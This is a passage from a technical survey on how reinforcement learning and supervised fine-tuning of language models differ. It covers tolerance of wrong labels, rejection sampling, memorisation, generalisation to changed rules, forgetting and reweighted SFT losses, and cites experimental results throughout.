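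RL can also fail badly on wrong labels. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, trained several models on majority-vote answers to mathematics problems. A version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.6% on MATH-500 before this training. GRPO lowered the score to 50.4%, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 73.0% with the same labels. It is risky to draw conclusions about RL in general from a single method when two versions of one algorithm differ by over 22 points.

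### Recovery after corrupted SFT

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, by Misra and colleagues, is the largest study to combine the two methods with corrupted data, but it applies them one after the other. They first trained OLMo-2-1B with GRPO and sorted the model's wrong solutions into six types of error, such as a miscalculation, a wrong operator or a forgotten step. They then inserted these errors into the worked solutions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and carried each wrong number through the later steps.

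The experiments covered six types of error, two places in the solution (the first or last equation), and ten shares of corrupted solutions, from 10% to 100%. The error was in the working, the final answer or both. Combining these gave 360 corrupted settings, and one more setting used only correct solutions. Each setting had its own SFT run, followed by GRPO.

Average pass@2 after SFT fell from 43.61% to 13.80% as corruption rose, but GRPO then raised it to about 60% at every corruption level. In the worst single setting, the model scored almost zero after SFT. Even so, no setting finished more than 1.83 points below the 60.71% reached after GRPO when SFT had used correct solutions.

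GRPO's rewards were correct, so the experiment shows recovery from a bad start but doesn't test tolerance of bad rewards. It also doesn't show that recovery requires RL, because a second round of SFT on correct solutions might repair the damage too, and the study doesn't include that comparison.

The damage from SFT may also have been easy to repair. On average, the largest losses came from training on solutions with correct working and a wrong final answer. A model trained on these can learn to work a problem out correctly and then give a different answer, which a reward for the final answer corrects directly.

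GRPO without SFT reached only 35.00%, partly because the model formatted its answers badly and the scoring was strict. SFT on just eight three-line examples of nonsense arithmetic, such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised the score after GRPO to 69.30%, higher than SFT on thousands of correct solutions did. Those eight examples can only have taught the model how to lay out an answer. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT supplied the form of the answers and RL the reasoning, though they tested only one small model on one dataset.

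Even with good rewards, RL can't always make up for SFT on corrupted data. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) found that RL worked about as well after SFT on wrong solutions as after SFT on right ones, as long as each solution was an attempt at the question it was paired with. When the researchers shuffled the solutions among the questions, later RL became extremely ineffective. Presumably, the model had learned to ignore the question, so its rollouts rarely earned a reward.

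The speech experiment tested a reward that contained the same errors as the SFT data. When SFT and then GRPO used Whisper Tiny's transcripts, GRPO lowered the error rate from 32.1% to 22.8%, whereas GRPO alone reached 14.1%. SFT had taught the student Whisper's mistakes, so a given wrong word now appeared in more than 95% of rollouts. The rollouts also received nearly equal rewards, which left GRPO little to learn from. With correct transcripts, SFT followed by GRPO gave the best result of all. Developers who suspect that their labels contain errors should therefore be wary of using them for both SFT and GRPO.

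### Repeated selection

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning falls between SFT and RL. The model samples answers, a checker accepts some of them, and SFT trains the model on the accepted ones. This never directly lowers the probability of a rejected answer. If the method can tolerate checker errors, that tolerance can't depend on negative advantages or on comparisons within a group.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and the checker has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 20% each. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 40 of the 50 right ones and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so 80% of the accepted answers are right. If SFT makes the model match these proportions, it will answer correctly 80% of the time. In a second round, the checker accepts 64 of 80 right answers and 4 of 20 wrong ones, so 94% of the accepted answers are right. A third round raises this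 to about 98%.

Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, so after n rounds

odds = starting odds × (TPR / FPR)ⁿ

The factor is 4 in this example. It is above 1 whenever J is positive, the same condition the averaging argument gives for RL. With 40% of rewards flipped, the factor is only 1.5, and reaching 98% takes ten rounds.

The new answers in each round are essential. SFT on the first batch alone would stay at 80% under ordinary sampling, however many passes it made, because it matches a fixed set of labels. With new answers, the checker makes new random errors, so a wrong answer persists only if the checker mistakenly accepts it every time.

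This argument fails when errors recur. Suppose 10 of the 50 wrong answers contain a common mistake that the checker always accepts, and it always rejects the other 40. Both initial error rates are still 20%.

| Share of right answers | 20% random errors | 40% random errors | Same mistake always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 round | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| After 2 rounds | 94% | 69% | 76% |
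| After 3 rounds | 98% | 77% | 72% |
| After 10 rounds | over 99.9% | 98% | 35% |

The first round gives the same 80% as before, but after that the common mistake becomes more frequent, because the checker rejects a fifth of the right answers and none of the mistaken ones. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports an extreme case in practice. On a set of competition problems where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's majority answers were nearly all wrong, training made the model's answers increasingly consistent with one another while its accuracy fell to zero.

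The calculation assumes that SFT copies the proportions exactly and that the model sometimes gets the question right. Under these assumptions, repeated selection is enough to overcome random errors. If the model draws new answers before every small update, imitating the accepted ones is equivalent to using the policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline. The more important distinction for random noise is therefore between learning from a fixed set of answers and repeatedly selecting from new ones.

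The screen-clicking experiment gives this some support under real noise. Full RL beat SFT by 4.3 points, and RL that reinforced only rewarded guesses, which is a form of repeated selection, beat it by 2.6. However, the 2.6-point gain is based on that method's best score during training, and the forgiving reward may account for part of it.

### GRPO against rejection sampling

If selection were the full explanation, rejection sampling with enough rounds should do about as well as GRPO. Chaudhry (2026) compared the two in *Is It RL or Data?*, using an exact checker. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on counting puzzles, which require filtering and transforming a range of whole numbers in several steps, then computing a result such as a sum or a median.

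Both methods used the same questions. Rejection sampling drew 192 answers per question from the untrained model and then fine-tuned on the correct ones. GRPO sampled new answers at each of its 300 steps. On the easy and mixed sets, each method sampled 19,200 answers in total. The curated set kept only the questions from the mixed set that the untrained model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The table gives average accuracy on 300 new puzzles over three seeds. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

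| Training questions | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| 73 curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Chaudhry also ran three rounds of rejection sampling on the curated questions, each with answers from the latest model. This raised accuracy from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. The rest could come from several factors that the experiment doesn't separate: learning from failures, comparing answers within a group, sampling new answers 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate, or the larger number of answers that GRPO sampled on this set.

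One likely reason is that rejection sampling trained mostly on questions the model could already answer. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 questions were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers came from them. GRPO samples eight answers each time it draws a question and gives a rare success a large advantage. On the hardest third of the test, GRPO trained on the mixed set scored 58.0%, compared with 29.0% for the untrained model and at most 29.7% for one round of rejection sampling. Capping the number of accepted answers per question might narrow the gap.

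GRPO made the model much more likely to give right answers that it had already given occasionally, which is what repeated selection should do. It did not enlarge the range of puzzles the model could solve. Given 64 attempts, the untrained model already solved 98.0% of a sample of 100 test puzzles, slightly more than the GRPO models did.

GRPO's lead over one round of rejection sampling is fairly secure on this test. Chaudhry tuned rejection sampling with 27 trial runs and GRPO with none. GRPO's answers were longer, and about 8% of those on the mixed and curated sets hit the length limit and counted as wrong. Even if every truncated GRPO answer was wrong and every truncated rejection-sampling answer was right, GRPO would still lead by at least 6 points. On harder puzzles from outside the training range, between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion about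 those puzzles.

The 30% figure is much less certain. It is based on a 3.2-point gain with three seeds, and running the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. The comparison also covers only one model and one kind of puzzle. Chaudhry cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, in which a method that trained only on accepted answers was competitive with GRPO. That method sampled from the current model at every iteration and used about 860,000 problems, so more frequent sampling and more varied questions may close most of the gap.

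Because the checker made no errors, the study doesn't measure tolerance of noise. GRPO already led by 8 to 11 points with perfect rewards, so a similar lead with faulty ones would not show that it tolerates errors better. A comparison of tolerance should measure how far each method falls below its own score with an accurate checker. Chaudhry did not add random errors to the checker for GRPO and for repeated rejection sampling, which would test whether selection alone explains RL's tolerance.

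## Does supervised fine-tuning memorise and reinforcement learning generalise?

In the few experiments that gave both methods the same faulty labels, RL usually kept more of its accuracy than SFT. Whether this is because SFT memorises and RL generalises depends on what "memorise" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

### Four meanings of memorisation

| Meaning | What the model does | A typical test |
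|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Reproduces training text almost word for word | Give the start of a training example and compare the continuation with the original |
| Label fitting | Gives the training label for a training question, even if the label is wrong | Check the answers to wrongly labelled training questions |
| Rule binding | Keeps using the rule or wording from training after the prompt changes it | Change the rule in the prompt |
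| Contaminated recall | Answers a test question from memory because it appeared in pretraining | Cut a test question short and see whether the model completes it |

A model can do one of these without the others. Du and colleagues trained a small transformer on faulty additions, and it fitted nearly all the wrong labels but still solved new additions. A card-game model that still counts a king as 10 after the prompt has changed the king's value to 13 shows rule binding, but it may do so on a hand it has never seen. Contaminated recall starts in pretraining, not in SFT or RL, although the work on uninformative rewards suggested that RL may strengthen it.

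The slogan that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises comes from Chu and colleagues. They define memorisation in a footnote as verbatim recall, but they mainly test whether a model is tied to the rule it was trained on. A low score under a changed rule doesn't show that the model can recite its training examples.

### The card game and the navigation task

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks. One was the card game described in the first section, in which the face cards took new values in the test. In the other, the model followed written directions through real city streets, choosing a move at each step. The moves were compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative directions such as "slightly right" in the test. Each task had a text version and one in which the model had to recognise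 the cards or landmarks in images.

Two further tests kept the rules and changed only the images. A model trained on black cards had to play with red ones, and a model trained on routes in New York had to navigate in other cities.

The researchers first trained the model with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of compute. In the table, the scores for navigation with new move names are the share of individual steps the model got right, and the other scores are the share of tasks it solved.

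| Test | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new move names | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new move names | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

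RL raised all six scores, while SFT lowered them. But under changed rules, much of the gap between them comes from SFT's losses. RL added only 3 to 3.5 points in the card game with new card values, and the models still failed on about 85% of hands. In text navigation, RL's gain of 11 points in per-step accuracy matters more than it seems, because a route requires many correct steps in a row. If errors were independent, raising per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8% would raise the chance of completing a ten-step route from 12% to 43%.

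RL's largest gain came in the new cities, where the percentages match 3 routes out of 18 at the start, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL. If the test had 18 routes, SFT lost one route and RL gained 11.

Some of RL's advantage in the card game depended on repeated attempts. After each answer, the model received feedback from a checker on what was wrong and could try again. For the same compute, RL's gain under the new card values was 0.48 points with one attempt and 5.99 points with ten.

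The image version of the card game is weaker evidence about generalisation, because SFT also did worse than RL under the training rule. Ten more SFT runs with other settings did not fix this. Chu and colleagues found that SFT made the model worse at recognising the cards, whereas RL made it better.

RL also needed a suitable starting point. Every RL run on the card game that began from the original model failed, because the model wrote long, rambling responses that the checker could not score. RL could not fix a checkpoint that had gone through too much SFT either. That model kept applying the training rule, so RL doesn't reliably correct a model that SFT has tied to one rule.

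### A single prompt template

SFT's fall to 1.3% in text navigation could mean that the model had forgotten how to navigate, or that it still knew where to go but wrote "north" when it should have written "left". In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) designed a test to distinguish the two.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. The training examples gave only the answer. In Sokoban, the moves were called "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, but the test prompt renamed them, for instance to the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the usual names and none with the new ones.

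The researchers then left the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old names. Qwen's score rose to 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction. Llama showed the same pattern, scoring 92% under the usual names, 0% under the new ones, and 90% when the prompt used the new names but the answers were scored by the old ones. In the card game, Llama scored 71% under the training rule, 0% when face cards counted as 5, and 68% when the prompt gave the new rule but the answers were scored by the training rule.

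Lin and colleagues blame the fixed prompt. Because the prompt was identical in every training example, the model could predict the answers without using the instructions. This doesn't explain every case. In the card game, Qwen scored 61% under the training rule. When the prompt made face cards worth 5, it scored 23% under the new rule but only 1% when graded by the old one, so it wasn't just applying the old rule.

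They tested two remedies, varying the prompt and training on worked reasoning instead of answers alone. To vary the prompt, they gave the moves random names in each Sokoban example and used several sets of values for the face cards. The table gives Qwen's results, with RL for comparison. The RL runs started from a model that had been through ten steps of SFT on worked reasoning.

| Training | Sokoban, usual names | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, training rule | Cards, face cards = 5 | Cards, face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
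|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 23% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 71% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, both remedies | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 89% | 29% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts almost eliminated the failure on renamed moves. The card-game results don't support Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts also resolve the failures Chu and colleagues found. When face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, as in the original test, varied prompts raised Qwen's score only from 6% to 7% and Llama's from 0% to 6%. Worked reasoning alone raised both models' scores to 86%. The models apparently struggled with more than following the instruction, since the new values were also larger than any number in the training hands.

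The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites three more studies in which models fine-tuned without worked reasoning lost accuracy or generalised poorly.

With both remedies, SFT did better than RL in every column of the table, but these results may understate what RL can do. After RL, Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, compared with 99% after SFT with both remedies, so its RL training had gone badly even on the task it practised. RL still did better than SFT on hands of five cards, with 37% against 23%. The figures for every method come from the checkpoint with the best average across these tests, so they are all somewhat optimistic.

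Varying the prompt during training also changes what the test measures, because a model trained with several sets of face-card values has already seen the kind of change it is tested on. In the original experiment, the RL model trained under only one rule and still improved under a new one. So SFT can teach a model to read the rule if the examples require it, but RL seems to depend less on such examples.

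### What RL restores after SFT

Chu and colleagues mainly compared models at the end of training. Jin and colleagues followed Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B through SFT and then RL on the text version of the card game, testing them throughout with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13.

| Stage | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint during SFT | 17.52% | 19.67% |
| End of SFT | 8.97% | 17.09% |
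| After RL | 15.38% | 19.66% |

Both models did best under the new rule about a fifth of the way through SFT, then got worse while their accuracy under the training rule kept rising. RL restored nearly all the accuracy Qwen had lost under the new rule. The paper reports that Llama recovered 85% of its loss, but it is 75% by these figures. RL also reduced both models' accuracy under the training rule.

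Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly restores an ability that SFT had damaged. Their results also suggest that stopping SFT early would have worked as well as continuing it and then repairing the damage with RL. But to know when to stop, a developer would need test questions with a changed rule, which the researchers used to choose their best checkpoint.

The evidence is much stronger for Llama than for Qwen. The percentages are consistent with a test of 234 hands. If so, Qwen's score fell by six hands and then rose by six, which could easily be chance.

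An analysis of the models' weights supports the idea of restoration. It used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into a set of directions and the strength of each. Training hardly changed the strengths but rotated the directions. Resetting the directions to their pretrained values in the first quarter of the layers, or for the strongest fifth of the directions, recovered 70% to 80% of the performance under the new rule. Since this required no further training, SFT had apparently suppressed the ability without erasing it.

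They also tried the reverse, giving the RL-trained models the directions from the end of SFT. Llama's score under the new rule fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, and Qwen's from 19.8% to 19.0%. SFT and RL rotated the weights by almost the same angles, so the final directions mattered rather than the amount of rotation.

RL could recover only part of the loss once SFT had gone on too long, which agrees with what Chu and colleagues found.

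### From mathematics to other subjects

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested a model on new subjects, a much larger change than a new value for a king. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems, then gave it twelve sets of questions from outside mathematics, including science, healthcare, planning, everyday reasoning and Chinese exam questions.

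RL raised the average score on the twelve sets from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did much worse, reaching 34.9 when the solutions came from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 38.7 when they came from the RL-trained model. In mathematics itself, SFT did about as well as RL. So far, these results fit the slogan that SFT memorises and RL generalises.

But RL had sampled eight solutions per problem and SFT had trained on one, so the researchers enlarged the SFT dataset. With about 39,600 correct solutions, the number RL had produced during training, SFT did almost as well as RL. They then added about 98,600 incorrect solutions to match RL's total as well. The table gives the average scores outside mathematics after SFT on this larger dataset.

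| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 |
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT, all solutions from the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |
| SFT, 50% from each | 42.9 |
| SFT, 10% from the RL-trained model, 90% from Qwen3-14B | 41.3 |
| SFT, all solutions from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |

Hou and colleagues say that the best mixture makes SFT generalise better than RL. SFT leads by 0.6 points, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4, not counting differences between training runs, so the result supports a tie. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

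The number of different solutions mattered more than the amount of computation. Three passes over the correct solutions took nearly as much computation as one pass over the full set but gave lower scores outside mathematics. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more solutions to better coverage of rarely used methods.

About 71% of the solutions in the full dataset were wrong, but this did not hurt SFT. When the researchers replaced roughly 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones, the score changed only from 43.7 to 43.4. This is probably because most of the steps in the wrong solutions were sound. Two language models graded the steps in samples of these solutions, and judged them right or mostly right in 91% and 82% of cases. The researchers checked 200 grades from each model by hand, and disagreed with 3 of the first model's and 15 of the second's. This fits the earlier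 experiments on reasoning traces, where a wrong final answer did little harm if most of the steps were usable. It provides little evidence about training on solutions that are wrong throughout.

The average scores also partly measure whether a model answers in the expected format. A model trained by SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the grading program probably failed to find most of the answers. The same model scored 0.8% on a related test, MMLU-Pro+. These two tests account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points by which RL led that model. On five of the other tests, RL changed the original model's score by at most one point. Much of what looks like better reasoning in new subjects may therefore be more reliable answer formatting.

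### Data from RL-trained models

A defender of the slogan could reasonably reply that, in both studies, RL found the behaviour that generalises and SFT only copied it. In the best mixture for Qwen2.5-7B, 90% of the solutions came from a model that had already been trained with RL on the same problems. With the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT stayed 7 points below RL. Lin and colleagues produced their worked reasoning by training Qwen3-8B with RL on each task, sampling 16 responses per question, and keeping only the correct ones.

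The reply limits what these studies show, but it doesn't establish that SFT memorises and RL generalises as a general rule. If SFT can pass on an improvement that extends to other subjects, the SFT loss doesn't by itself force a model to memorise, and the training data must account for much of the difference. The reply does weaken the practical case for replacing RL with SFT, because someone has to run RL to get the data.

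These solutions may also have worked so well because they resemble what the original model would write, since the RL-trained model started as the same Qwen2.5-7B. That resemblance could matter more than the RL. SFT on correct solutions sampled from the original model would help separate the two explanations, because it would involve no RL. Chaudhry's comparison on counting puzzles comes closest to this, and GRPO still did better. But those tests used new puzzles of the same kind, so they don't show what would happen in other subjects.

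### Measuring word-for-word recall

None of these experiments measures verbatim recall, the sense of memorisation given in Chu and colleagues' footnote. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) measured it for RL with a reward model in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They trained Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, to complete Python programs. They counted an example as memorised if the model, given the prompt, produced a continuation that differed from the original by no more than about 10% of its characters, and a control model never trained on that example did not do so.

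The model memorised 17.6% of the examples after SFT on them, and 0.9% after RL with a reward model trained on them. The researchers also planted invented file paths that contained people's names. The SFT model reproduced these in 50% of completions and the RL model in none.

The difference is large, but it comes mostly from what text each model was given. SFT trained the model directly on the target text. In RL, the model was given only the prompts, and the target text influenced it only through a score for each completion. A score can't convey a line of code unless the model happens to write something close to it. A third method, IPO, trains directly on preference data without a reward model or RL. Two Gemma models trained with IPO memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the same code examples, though almost none of the file paths.

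During RL training, the model processes the prompts but not the targets. Even so, it could complete fewer than 0.5% of the prompts from memory after 70 passes through the data. The figure was below 1% in tests with larger models and other datasets.

RL also didn't reliably erase what a model had memorised during SFT. Pappu and colleagues followed 319 examples memorised during SFT, and 43% to 47% of them were still memorised after RL. They write in their abstract that most such examples survive, but these figures are slightly under half. The model reproduced the file paths in 54.8% of completions before RL. That rate stayed the same after RL with a strong KL penalty but fell to 12.6% with a weak one.

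Later work found that questions used in RL training can be recovered from the trained model. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the opening markers of a conversation, with no question, and let them continue. Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a Qwen2.5 model further trained with RL, typically wrote a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. Among 100,000 such outputs, the researchers found several questions that matched the RL training data word for word.

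They also compared the probability of each training question before and after RL. Many questions became more likely, and some probabilities rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, a factor of a million. This surprised them, because RL rewards answers and doesn't directly train the model to write questions. RL may have made the model more likely to write mathematics questions in general, but then unseen questions in the same style should also have become more likely.

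They applied the same technique to OLMo 2 13B to recover SFT data. Matching by meaning found at least ten times as much as matching by characters, which found almost nothing. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice question with different wrong options. The character match was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, although the question was clearly the same. Pappu and colleagues used character matching to get their low figures for RL, so those figures could miss this looser kind of recall.

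Barbero and colleagues show that RL-trained models can recite some training questions, but they don't give a recall rate that can be compared with one for SFT models.

### What survives of the slogan

The best-supported version of the claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises is much narrower. If every training example has the same instructions and gives only the answer, prolonged SFT tends to make a model keep following those instructions even when it is given different ones, while RL from a moderately trained SFT checkpoint usually doesn't. The evidence comes from a few games and a navigation task, with models of 7 to 11 billion parameters.

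SFT makes a model more likely than RL does to reproduce training answers verbatim, largely because RL doesn't show the model those answers. The most direct evidence on label fitting is Kumar and colleagues' speech experiment, in which models trained with GRPO reproduced fewer of the labels' errors than models trained with SFT, but still a substantial number.

SFT can generalise. When trained on enough varied solutions, it matched RL outside mathematics, although those solutions came mostly from RL.

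The slogan is also a weak explanation for tolerance of noise. Random reward errors should average out, so RL should be able to learn despite them, whether or not what it learns carries over to new rules. Adding wrong labels to Lin and colleagues' training data would directly test the link between generalisation and noise tolerance. If SFT is sensitive to wrong labels because of rule binding, varied prompts should make it more tolerant of them as well as better at following new instructions.

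## Why the two methods might differ

If better generalisation doesn't explain why RL tolerates wrong rewards, some other difference between the methods must. Researchers have pointed out that RL trains on the model's own answers, that SFT makes its largest updates towards improbable targets, and that a reward carries little information. Others argue that RL mostly selects among abilities the model already has, or that it benefits from failed answers. Most of these proposals aim to explain forgetting or generalisation, so their implications for wrong labels must be inferred.

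### Staying close to the starting model

RL can only reinforce answers that the model already gives, so it shifts probability among them, whereas SFT pulls the model towards whatever text the dataset contains. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that, of all the ways to solve a new task, RL therefore finds one close to the starting model in KL divergence.

In the toy model of 17 × 6, the right replies A, D and E start at 30%, 10% and 2%. The always-right policy nearest to the starting model keeps these proportions, giving A 71% of the time, D 24% and E 5%. Its divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.42), or 0.87. A model that SFT has trained to give only E is just as accurate, but its divergence is ln(1/0.02), or 3.91.

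Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy gradient converges to the nearest fully rewarded policy. Their proof treats training as repeatedly selecting the rewarded answers and refitting the model to them. Ordinary training, however, favours the rewarded answers that the model already gives more often. The toy model samples A three times as often as D, so A's score rises three times as fast, and A gains on D as well as on the wrong replies. But even a policy that always gave A would have a divergence of only 1.20.

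"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with many settings for each method and no KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, RL models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while SFT models lost much of theirs. A model's divergence from the starting model predicted how much it forgot, with an R² of 0.96 in a small image task and 0.71 in language models.

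In the image task, any even digit counted as a right answer for an image of an even digit, so many different labellings were correct. The researchers calculated the correct labelling nearest to the model's existing predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. SFT can therefore keep a model close to its starting point if its targets are close to what the model already predicts.

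*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most settings. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model still caused more forgetting than RL, but sampling new answers before each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially.

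Newer experiments suggest that the source of the answers may matter less than it seemed. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, ran SFT with lower learning rates and smaller batches. On tool use, this lowered accuracy by 1.03 points, or one question in a test of 97, but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. In the setting where Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from SFT, a better-tuned SFT run matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model then learned less of the new task. The smaller batches, which allow more updates per pass through the data, may explain the different result.

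Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, better isolated the effect of which model wrote the training text. They trained small models to imitate a larger model's token probabilities on text written by either the small model or the large one. At a low learning rate, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11 to 14 points, whichever model had written the text. However, training on the small model's own text helped it solve harder versions of the number puzzle Countdown.

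On-policy data and gentle updates are therefore two ways to stay close to the starting model. Gentle updates may also explain why, in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), RL preserved more of a model's internal circuits than SFT did but learned the new task more slowly.

Closeness should protect a model from wrong labels that it would rarely produce itself. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that wrong labels the model couldn't produce did less harm than those it could. But closeness offers little protection against mistakes the model often makes. If the key for 17 × 6 wrongly lists 112, which the toy model answers 25% of the time, the nearest fully rewarded policy always answers 112, and its divergence from the toy model is only 1.39.

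Closeness predicts that RL will preserve old abilities, but not that it will extend a new skill to new rules. It still fits the card-game results of Chu and colleagues, where much of RL's lead under changed rules came from a drop in SFT's performance.

### Strong pulls towards improbable targets

*On the Generalization of SFT* blames a weight hidden in the SFT gradient. To derive it, take the SFT update for a reference answer y* and write it as a sum over all the answers the model could give:

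∇ log π(y* | x) = Σ over all y of π(y | x) × (1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The symbol 1[y = y*] equals 1 if y is the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so only the term for y* remains in the sum, and π cancels in that term. The right-hand side is the policy gradient described in the first section, with a reward only for an exact match and a weight of 1/π(y | x).

Because the weight cancels, SFT pushes up the score of a target token with probability p by 1 − p. This push is larger for less probable tokens but never more than 1.

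The paper's remedy multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, p, and treats p as a constant when calculating the gradient. The push on the token's logit then becomes p(1 − p).

| Probability of the target token | Push under SFT | Push after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Suppose a model working out 17 × 6 reaches the step 7 × 6 and gives the right token "42" a probability of 90% and the wrong token "52" a probability of 2%. Under SFT, an example with the wrong token produces an update almost ten times as large as an example with the right one. After reweighting, the update from the right token is more than four times as large as the update from the wrong one.

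Reweighting also changes what training converges to. Suppose a question has two possible answers, 60% of its labels are right, and the model gives the right answer with probability p. The net push towards the right answer is

- SFT: 0.6(1 − p) − 0.4p = 0.6 − p
- Reweighted: 0.6p(1 − p) − 0.4p(1 − p) = 0.2p(1 − p)

The SFT push disappears when p reaches 60%, so the model matches its labels. The reweighted push stays positive until p reaches 100%. With 40% of rewards flipped and J at 0.2, the reweighted push equals the expected policy gradient without division by the standard deviation. In this simple case, a supervised loss on a fixed dataset tolerates random errors just as RL does, because it also maximises p instead of matching the labels.

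The published experiments mostly test the reweighted loss on ordinary data without added errors, and its benefits depend on the task. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) later tested the loss on medical questions, and *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) later tested it on tasks that included puzzles about letters drawn with text characters, which are rare in pretraining data. The table gives average accuracy from all three studies.

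| Task | Model | Before | SFT | Reweighted SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| Factual questions | not specified | 31.2% | 36.6% | 30.1% |
| Medicine, 10,000 examples | Llama-2-7B | 31.4% | 33.4% | 29.2% |
| Medicine, 100,000 examples | Llama-2-7B | 31.4% | 35.7% | 38.1% |
| Letter puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |

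Reweighting helps when the model already assigns fairly high probability to the correct tokens. If those tokens start out improbable, reweighting gives them almost no weight.

Zhu and colleagues add that the reweighted loss lets the model drift away from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty to this loss raised the medical score after 10,000 examples from 29.2% to 42.0%. The penalty did not improve ordinary SFT, which scored 31.0% with it, so the two changes seem to work together.

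The derivation also doesn't quite support the remedy. It gives a weight for the whole answer, but when the researchers weighted whole answers by their probability, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8%, no better than before training. The probability of a long solution is so small that almost no training signal remains. Only the token-by-token version works, and the policy-gradient argument alone doesn't explain why.

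The gains may come more from ignoring unfamiliar style than from ignoring errors. The tokens that ended up least probable after reweighted training were mostly punctuation and connecting words, such as "the" and "let". Li and colleagues got almost the same gains in mathematics by skipping every token with a probability below 20%. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) narrows the harmful tokens further, to those where the model was confident of a different token. Leaving these out of training nearly eliminated forgetting.

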